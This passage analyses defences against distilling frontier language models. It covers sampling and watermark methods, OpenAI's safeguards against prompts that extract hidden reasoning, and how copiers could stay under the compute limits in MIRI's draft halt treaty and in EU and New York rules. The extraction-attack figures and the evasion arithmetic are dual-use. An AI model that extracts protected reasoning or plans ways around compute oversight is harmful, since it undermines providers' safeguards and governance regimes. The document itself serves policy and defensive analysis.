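A reader loses little, because "multiply 12 by 3", "we get 36" and "the answer is 36" all lead to the right number. A student model, however, less often sees the step that names the method. This distortion skews every answer in the same direction, so it doesn't cancel out over many answers as ordinary sampling errors do.

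The rule can also add words that don't belong. If the teacher gives a word one chance in 10,000 and the worse proxy makes it ten times as likely as the better one, the factor is 100 and the word appears about 1% of the time. This may explain some examples from a talk, also called *Antidistillation Sampling*, by one of the researchers. The traces were mostly reasonable, but the one for a problem about schoolchildren's money contained codes from XML-RPC, a protocol that computers use to call each other's programs.

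In the main experiments the teacher had 7 billion weights and the student was a Llama model with about 3 billion. The proxy was a Qwen model, so the effect carried over to a student of a different design. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the teacher scored 72% and a student trained on its ordinary traces scored 52%. When the defence lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 4%, the student's score fell to as low as 40%. Making the teacher's word choice more random lowered its accuracy by the same amount but left the student at about 52%. In another comparison the teacher dropped from 90% to 89% and the student from 65% to 56%.

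These are large effects for a small loss in the teacher's performance, but the copier still gains something. In one experiment, training on the traces hurt a student more than it helped only when the defence was strong enough to lower the teacher's score to about 70%, which few customers would accept.

Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of how much a defence harms honest users. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that a defence should also keep the reasoning fluent, since an unnatural trace is harder to imitate but less useful to an honest reader. Copiers may notice it too, and the American agencies say that the Chinese companies already check answers for tampering. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore alters only a few influential parts of each trace. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*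 (2026) rewrites the trace after the model finishes it, and reports that students fell to about 10% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, which is no better than guessing. However, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that training the student further with reinforcement learning can undo defences that looked effective straight after distillation.

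### Sharing random numbers between accounts

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes only the random numbers used to pick words. "Lossless" means that each answer follows the model's ordinary probabilities and that the answers one account receives are independent of each other. The definition does not cover the combined answers received by someone who holds many accounts.

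The provider sorts queries by meaning into thousands of groups, called buckets, and counts how many queries each account has sent to each bucket. It uses a secret key to derive the seed from the bucket and the count. Every account's first query in a given bucket gets the same seed, every account's second query gets another, and so on.

In the pencil example, the next word is "multiply" if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.60, "we" if it falls between 0.60 and 0.90, and "the" if it is higher. Suppose the question is sent once from each of ten accounts. Ordinary sampling uses a separate random number for each account, so a copier who owns all ten can expect about six answers with "multiply", three with "we" and one with "the". With a shared seed, all ten accounts get the same number, say 0.72, and every answer continues with "we". An honest user with one account still has a 60%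 chance of seeing "multiply", because the secret number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If that user asks ten times, the answers vary as usual.

The copier therefore pays for ten answers but learns from only one. In the simplest version of the defence, the 1/√(*KT*) bound for a copier with *K* accounts sending *T* queries each weakens to 1/√*T*, which is about seven times as large for 50 accounts. When the accounts ask different questions, *N*, the number of buckets the questions fall into, replaces *K* in the bound, which also gains extra terms for imperfect sorting. The defence is therefore strongest against a copier with many accounts and a narrow subject.

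The researchers tested it on language models by having Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion weights, answer ten wordings of each question and then training smaller students on the answers. Questions in the same bucket shared a seed only 70% of the time, to imitate imperfect sorting. GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, and the last column is computed from the others.

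| Test | Student | Before training | Ordinary sampling | Shared seeds | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 | 64% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 | 74% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 | 61% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 | 81% |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 | 56% |

In every case the student kept more than half of what it would have gained. (The paper's prose gives larger losses on GSM8K, but only the table's figures add up.) A test with image generators suggests that the defence's effect depends heavily on how reliably the seeds coincide. The researchers simulated 50 accounts and scored students by how far their images were from real ones, so lower scores are better. The student scored 8.5 without the defence, 9.2 with partial seed sharing and 21.1 with nearly complete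 sharing.

The paper also notes that, as a side effect, academic evaluators who send similar questions from many accounts would get less varied answers, so it recommends giving them approved access without shared seeds.

### What providers do now

Commercial providers rely mainly on hiding the reasoning trace, so copiers try to make the model reveal it. OpenAI tested its protection with automated attackers that tried to recover reasoning the model had produced for an earlier prompt. The attackers succeeded in 54.0% of attempts on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. IT之家 reports that these figures combine results from six attacking models, and that success in recovering reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

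OpenAI protects its models' hidden reasoning in several ways. It trained the models to refuse requests for their reasoning, and it uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to check queries for extraction attempts and answers for leaks. The service also ties the reasoning to the conversation that produced it, so if a user edits an earlier message, the service discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker safeguards cannot read the new models' reasoning.

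A copier who wanted a thousand traces, as in the s1 experiment, would need about 1,900 attempts at a success rate of 54% and 500,000 at 0.2%. The larger attack would be much easier to notice. But OpenAI ran this test itself, and no outsider has repeated it. The test also measures only the recovery of the model's real reasoning, which trace inversion doesn't require.

In their September 2026 advisory, the American agencies go further and ask providers to give suspected copiers worse answers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), providers can vary their responses, limit the depth of the reasoning, reach the same correct information by different paths or make the style inconsistent. They can also send suspects to a less capable model without telling them. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to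 degrade answers*, calls the secrecy the most striking part, since a provider would ordinarily block the account. Secrecy makes sense against copiers who switch to another route when blocked. But it also means that an honest customer whom the provider wrongly suspects gets worse answers and doesn't know to complain.

### Watermarks as evidence

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider hides in a model's word choice. In one common scheme, a secret key marks about half the vocabulary as favoured at each position, and the model picks favoured words slightly more often. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the favoured words. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* cites a 2024 finding by Sander and colleagues that a student model fine-tuned on watermarked text shows traces of the watermark, which a statistical test can detect even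 if only a small fraction of the training text was watermarked.

For example, an investigator could collect 10,000 words from a suspected student. If the student had not copied, about 50% of them should be favoured words, with a standard error of half a percentage point. A rate of 52% would be four standard errors above that, which would happen by chance in about one in 30,000 tests of innocent models.

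A watermark is detected only after the student has gained the ability, so it doesn't prevent copying. It gives the provider evidence for a lawsuit or a ban, and may deter copiers who expect to be investigated. Detecting it requires output from the suspected model, which is easy to get if the copier sells the model and hard if the copier keeps it private. Most schemes also slightly change the output probabilities of the provider's model.

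Watermarks would be more useful at a sealed facility than on a commercial service, because the operators could give each of the few users a separate key. A mark found in an outside model would then point to the user whose answers had leaked. States would have to trust whoever held the keys. The facility could publish a hash of each key in advance, as Anthropic does for unpatched flaws, so that nobody could invent a key later to incriminate a rival. The verifier would also need the keys to reproduce the same words when re-running logged answers.

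### Restrictions that only a sealed model could impose

Altering the words is less suited to a sealed model than to a commercial service. Savani and colleagues tested their method on visible reasoning traces, which a facility could withhold. Even a small loss of accuracy matters when the answer is a diagnosis, and a verifier repeating the computation would also have to run the proxy copies. Shared seeds avoid both problems, because they don't change the model's probabilities and the verifier can recompute each seed from the log. But they only hinder copiers who use many accounts. If a facility gave each approved user one account, it would have few accounts to link, and a copier who sent every question through a single account would lose nothing.

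The operators could instead restrict who gets answers, how many, and in what form.

| Restriction | Cost in usefulness | Route it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A few named users | most hospitals and firms get no help | an approved user trains on the answers or sells them, or a thief takes them |
| Fixed answer formats | no explanations, programs or proofs | the answers serve as labels or grades for another model |
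| Low volume | no routine use | a small, well-chosen set, or one valuable finding |
| Human review of each answer | delay, expense, and reviewers who learn the findings | lessons that a reviewer doesn't recognise |
| Reading on site, with no copies of the text | no use inside the customer's own software | notes, memory and whatever the customer builds afterwards |

Fixed formats sharply reduce the information in each answer. If a doctor may receive only one of 1,000 diagnosis codes, each answer carries at most about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). The imagined hospital's 365,000 answers a year would then come to roughly 460 kilobytes, compared with 730 megabytes for the same number of 500-token replies. An insider would also have very little room to hide pieces of the weights in the answers. But the doctor could no longer check the reasoning behind a surprising diagnosis, and a model can still learn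 from short answers, as one did from the answers to Gudibande and colleagues' factual questions.

Limits on volume still let the copier choose the questions. CNAS points out that a developer can target a specific skill by choosing what to ask as well as how much. If ten hospitals could each ask 20 questions a week, they could collect a thousand answers in five weeks. Limiting each hospital to 20 questions a year would prevent that, but hospitals could then consult the model only in rare emergencies, such as an unexplained outbreak.

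Human review is expensive at any larger scale. At three minutes per answer, reviewing the hospital's answers would take 18,250 hours a year, the work of about ten full-time reviewers for one customer. A reviewer who rewrote every answer in plain words would destroy any hidden message in the model's exact phrasing, and probably most of the signal behind subliminal learning, but would also destroy the watermark. Cutting content is harder to justify because, as Javaheri and colleagues observe, removing steps from a proof harms the researcher who asked for it as much as the copier.

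Keeping the raw text inside seems the strongest of these measures against distillation. Users would read the answers on a screen in a guarded room, without phones or cameras, and leave with a decision and perhaps some notes. At 30 words a minute, copying a thousand traces of 5,000 tokens by hand would take about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. A specialist could still bring a difficult case and leave with a diagnosis, but a one-sentence research finding would get out as easily as before, so a reading room would need a separate rule about AI research.

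The arrangement fails when the product of the work is itself text. A software maintainer can't repair a program with notes from a reading room. The complete patch has to be released to everyone who runs the software, and anyone who trains a model on it gets its full training value.

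## Whether a training halt would catch copying: MIRI's draft agreement and compute rules

A training halt could make leaks through permitted outputs matter less, because distillation passes on a skill only when somebody trains a student model on the answers. Whether the halt would restrict that training depends on how much of it a student needs and on what counts as training under the halt. A halt wouldn't cover research results, which people can use without training a student.

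### What MIRI's draft restricts

The draft agreement Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI in November 2025 is detailed enough to test whether a training halt would catch copying. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the halt through an inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body. Its main limits are on the computation used in a training run.

| Computation in one training run | Rule |
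|---|---|
| up to 10²² FLOP | no report and no approval |
| above 10²² FLOP | the developer reports the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | banned |
| above 10²⁴ FLOP | banned |

A developer who reports a run must submit all the training code and give the inspectorate supervised access to all the training data. Inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The inspectorate can ask for copies of the model during training and can order a pause. It can also grant exceptions, even above the limits, for purposes such as medical technology.

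These limits are low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the draft's threshold for a ban. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, keeps the same limits.

The draft would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a declared facility. Inspectors there would monitor the chips' use with cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared jobs. Smaller clusters could stay outside these facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a group with unmonitored chips could reach the reporting limit but would struggle to reach the level at which the ban applies.

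The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much stronger or much cheaper to train. The inspectorate could ban a line of research, and the member states would then have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing it.

### Running a model is not training it

Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone has trained a dangerous model, and they want people to be able to keep using existing models. They write that if running a model could already cause catastrophic harm, states would also need controls on inference, which would be "more invasive". A sealed model is in this category, so the draft doesn't attempt to cover it. They also think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work.

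The definitions have the same gap. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters (its weights). A facility that used a sealed model to write a million worked solutions would change no weights, so this would not count as training, however much computation it used.

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares that argues for a halt, includes a related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It has the same definition of training, but it also lists data generation among the "methods used to create frontier models" and restricts research that improves those methods. Using a sealed model to produce training data in a known way would therefore not break the treaty, but inventing a better way would. The November draft keeps the list, but its article on research no longer refers to it and instead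 restricts improvements to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems". The inspectorate would have to decide whether that covers a better recipe for synthetic data.

The approved list of techniques probably wouldn't stop a copier either. In a post explaining its limits, MIRI says monitored runs could use algorithms from before the agreement. Distillation is more than ten years old, so it would qualify unless the inspectorate left it off the list.

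MIRI also concedes in the post that its limits are a bet that 10²⁴ FLOP would not be enough to train a superintelligent system with the algorithms and data quality available before the agreement. A sealed model's answers would be better data than anyone outside the facility had before, at least on the subjects where the model leads. Releasing them would improve the data available for training without anyone carrying out forbidden research, and MIRI assumes that this improvement will not happen.

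### The computation a student needs

The rule of thumb from the discussion of Llama 4, six FLOP per active weight per token, gives the cost of training a student. For a student with 70 billion weights and a billion tokens of a sealed model's answers, the total is

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

This is about 1/24 of the reporting limit, and 16 H100s would finish in about 7.4 hours at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. The table repeats the calculation for the amounts of data in earlier sections, assuming the same student, one pass over the data and a thousand tokens per exchange.

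| Training data | Tokens | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s | Under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1's thousand traces | 4.7 million | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ | 2 minutes | no report |
| A billion tokens | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 7.4 hours | no report |
| The exchanges in Anthropic's February 2026 report | 16 billion | 6.7 × 10²¹ | 5 days | no report |
| Alibaba's exchanges, May to July 2026 | 151 billion | 6.3 × 10²² | 46 days | report and approval |
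| A trillion tokens | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10²³ | 10 months | banned |

A developer could thus train a student, without having to report the training, on everything that three Chinese companies collected in the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February. Each extra pass over the data would add compute, but the student trained on a billion tokens could make 23 passes before reaching the limit. Even a much larger student, with 288 billion active weights (as many as Behemoth), would use 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP for one pass over a billion tokens, a sixth of the limit.

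The s1 experiment's 26-minute training run used 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored. At the assumed speed, the run used about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1/400 of the reporting limit.

These examples are not unusual. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI chips, says that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used for pre-training, and lists distillation and the reuse of existing models as ways to stay under a compute threshold. One per cent of 10²⁴ FLOP is 10²² FLOP, so ordinary fine-tuning of the largest model the draft allows would stay below the reporting limit.

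A copier might also divide a long job into several training runs. The draft sets its limits per run, and neither its definitions nor its article on training specifies whether successive runs on the same model count together. Negotiators could close this loophole by adding a sentence, but a copier training on a billion tokens wouldn't need to divide the job.

Lowering the limit would not help much. To catch the billion-token student, states would have to cut the limit at least 24-fold, to 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP or less, and a single H100 can do that much computation in about five days. MIRI rates most consumer computers at a third to a tenth of an H100, so one could do it in two to seven weeks, though only with a smaller student that fits in its memory. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. A commenter on MIRI's post wrote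 that if 10²⁰ FLOP were enough to build superintelligence, a limit would be very impractical to enforce, and plans should not rely on one.

### What a halt would still prevent

The arithmetic covers only the last stage of making a student model, and the student has to start from a strong model. The weak models that Gudibande and colleagues trained to imitate ChatGPT in 2023 learned its style and little else. Under the draft agreement, nobody could use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new starting model or more than 10²³ FLOP to improve an old one, so copiers would mostly have to start from models that developers had published before the halt.

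Copiers may already have plenty of models to start from. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and accept that nobody can stop people from using the ones with public weights. The number has grown since then. If a halt waited until some model showed a dangerous capability, it would begin later than MIRI wants, and people would already have stronger open-weight models on their computers.

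Reinforcement learning uses more computation than imitation because the student has to write its own attempts as well as learn from them. Suppose the 70-billion-weight student makes 100 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks, at 10,000 tokens an attempt. Writing these ten billion tokens takes about two FLOP per weight per token and learning from them takes six, or 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in total. Two rounds would take 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, which is above the reporting limit. If only the learning counts, two rounds would take 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the limit. The draft lists reinforcement learning as a kind of training but leaves unclear whether the computation used to write the attempts counts.

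A copier who wanted a skill that takes many rounds to learn would therefore be easier to catch than one who needed only imitation. Hacking may be such a skill, since a program can score the attempts. The inspectorate would then see the training data, and might recognise a sealed model's answers or grades in it.

Scarce chips would limit students too. Most chips would be in declared facilities, where the inspectorate could slow the connections between chips. Scher and colleagues note that with 2025 algorithms, slow connections allow inference but not large-scale training. A copier would therefore need to own a small cluster or hide a larger one. Offering the student to millions of customers would also take many monitored chips, so commercial copying on the scale of 2026 would become difficult. However, an attacker doesn't need millions of customers, and a student with 70 billion weights, stored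 at one byte each, fits in the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single H100.

A halt would work best against broad copying. Transferring general ability might take about a trillion tokens, though that figure is a guess. At that size, training the student would exceed the 10²³ computation limit for existing models, and a facility releasing a billion tokens a day would need nearly three years to write the data. Someone copying only one narrow skill could stay under both the computation and output limits.

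### Counting the teacher's work: the European rules

A compute limit might catch more copying if it included the compute the teacher model uses to generate the training data. European rules do this in part. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that may pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what counts towards that threshold.

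| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Changing the model's weights | yes |
| Writing synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | yes |
| Training existing weights that the developer builds into the model | yes |
| Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible | no |
| Training the teacher | no |
| Training a separate model that scores attempts in reinforcement learning | no |
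| Research that helps only through lessons people learn from it | no |

If a model writes 100 answers and the developer keeps the best ten, the European Commission wants the computation behind all 100.

Counting the teacher's computation would not expose the billion-token student. A teacher with 288 billion active weights needs about 5.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to write a billion tokens, which brings the total for writing and training to about 10²¹. If the copier kept only one answer in ten, the total would be about 6.2 × 10²¹. Both totals are below MIRI's reporting limit, and the larger is about 1/1,600 of the European threshold.

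Counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would catch nearly every case. Training Behemoth took an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so any student of a model like it would exceed the limit immediately. But a model trained on ten of the teacher's answers would count the same as one trained on ten million, and a developer might not know that a purchased data set contained such answers.

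Under the guidelines, a developer who starts from another model's weights must count the computation that produced them, but one who copies the same model through its answers counts only the computation used to generate the answers. If the answers are public, the developer doesn't have to count even that. This matters less for the EU than it would for a halt, because crossing the EU's threshold triggers duties such as safety testing rather than a ban.

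### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislators tried to cover student models directly in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which they passed in June 2025. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a model could qualify as a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, or if it was made by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model and the computation for the student cost more than $5 million.

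Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version in March 2026. The amendment removed the distillation clause and the $100 million condition, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). This brought New York's definition into line with California's, which never mentioned distillation (DLA Piper, 2025). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

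The lost clause would have caught few copiers anyway. At $3 per chip-hour and the speed assumed above, $5 million buys about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training outright. Training the billion-token student would cost about $350. Even Llama 4 Maverick would have fallen outside the clause, because Behemoth's training probably used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

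The definition was also narrow. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) describes it as a supervised technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. This excludes a student as large as its teacher. It probably also excludes a student that copied only the teacher's skill at hacking, or one trained by reinforcement learning on the teacher's grades.

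A halt could use one feature of the clause, which made a student model's legal status depend on which model had taught it. A student could therefore qualify with far less than 10²⁶ operations of its own.

### American law on copying

It is unclear whether private law would deter copiers whom compute rules miss. Tiwari, a graduate law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in November 2026, reviews four branches of American law and concludes that distillation "is not obviously illegal". Her test case is a competitor who opens an account honestly, pays for access, stays within the usage limits and trains a model on the answers.

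Copyright is the first protection to fail, because a model's answers have no copyright of their own. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case in March 2026. Another court ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) that training on lawfully obtained books is fair use, which would make it harder to object to training on lawfully obtained answers.

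Trade secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, and a provider that sells answers to anyone is not keeping them secret. Tiwari thinks *Compulife v. Newman* might still support a claim. In that case, competitors of a company that sold life insurance quotes hired a hacker to collect 43 million quotes from its public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the appeals court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret and that collecting it with a bot could be improper. A court could reason the same way about millions of answers. However, the people in that case went beyond the permission that a public website gives its visitors and had also copied part of Compulife's code, whereas a paying customer has express permission to ask questions.

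Contract law is the most direct tool, since the main providers forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. But a contract binds only those who sign it, so a developer who buys transcripts from a data vendor, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, may not have breached any contract with Anthropic. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, requires unauthorised access, and a customer with a valid key is authorised.

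Tiwari's honest customer is the hardest case for the provider. The copiers of 2026 mostly used false names, and some used stolen payment cards or access keys, so they are easier to accuse of breach of contract, fraud or unauthorised access. The larger difficulty is reaching them in another country. Two bills in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and the BLADE Act, address foreign copying, but both were still in committee when Tiwari wrote. Neither would apply to one American company copying another's model. She proposes a federal law against systematic, large-scale extraction, even through authorised access, if the purpose is to replicate a competitor's model.

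Some of these gaps would shrink for a sealed model. Its answers would go to a few users, all bound by confidentiality agreements, so the operators could plausibly claim the answers as trade secrets until they published them. But published patches and theorems would remain open to anyone, and a law against replicating a competitor's model might not apply to a hospital that trained a diagnostic model for itself. These laws also exist to compensate owners, usually after the copying has happened.

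### A rule about where training data came from

Since a compute limit misses small students, a halt would also need a rule against training a model of any size on a sealed model's output without permission. The research restrictions in MIRI's draft apply regardless of the amount of computation, and the inspectorate may revise what they cover, so it could classify such training as banned research. It would first have to settle cases like the hospital group's diagnostic model, because the draft explicitly permits research on applications such as medical diagnosis.

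The definition would need care. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a technical book, treats distillation as the kind of synthetic data generation in which a stronger model writes the data and the developer wants to transfer that model's capability. An inspector can't tell a developer's purpose from a data set, and may not know which model is stronger at what. A simpler test would be whether the sealed model wrote, selected or judged any of the data, which would cover grades and rankings as well as answers. The book gives the example of Zephyr, a small model trained on outputs that stronger models had generated and ranked.

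The rule would also have to cover data made from the answers, such as a paraphrase or a reasoning trace rebuilt by trace inversion. But it would need a limit. If it covered everything written by the sealed model's students, their students, and so on, honest developers would soon be unable to tell whether they were complying. A workable version might cover the sealed model's own output, any rewrite of it by a person or program, and the output of any student known to have trained on it.

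Published outputs are a harder problem. The European Commission leaves public synthetic data out of its count because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. They may also be unable to recognize a software patch that a sealed model wrote and a maintainer released. Developers collect public code in bulk, so nearly all of them would break a ban on training on such patches. The rule would have to exempt published outputs, and the operators would have to treat each publication as permission for anyone to train on it. A copier could then ask an approved user to publish useful answers, so publication would need approval too.

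For training runs above 10²² FLOP, inspectors could check compliance using the training data, which MIRI's draft already lets them access. The rule could also require developers to record which model wrote each synthetic data set, who ran the model, when, and with what prompts. A program could search the training data for passages from the facility's log without showing the log to the developer. Paraphrasing would defeat this search, though a watermark might survive light editing.

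Existing law offers a modest start on record-keeping. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models in the EU have had to publish a summary of their training data, according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025). Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2025) reports that the Commission has issued a template. Inspectors can use the summary to decide what to look for, but it doesn't prove that the developer's list is complete.

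Below 10²² FLOP, inspectors would have no access to the training data and often wouldn't know that a student model existed, so they would depend on people to tell them. The draft protects whistleblowers who report prohibited training and offers them and their families asylum. Investigators could also test any student that its owner released and question the facility's few users. An agreement would bind more people than a contract, because each state would have to forbid such training to everyone on its territory, including anyone who bought a transcript second-hand. Three people with 16 chips and a stolen copy of a hospital's records could still train a student in an evening, and if they kept the student to themselves, inspectors would probably never find out.
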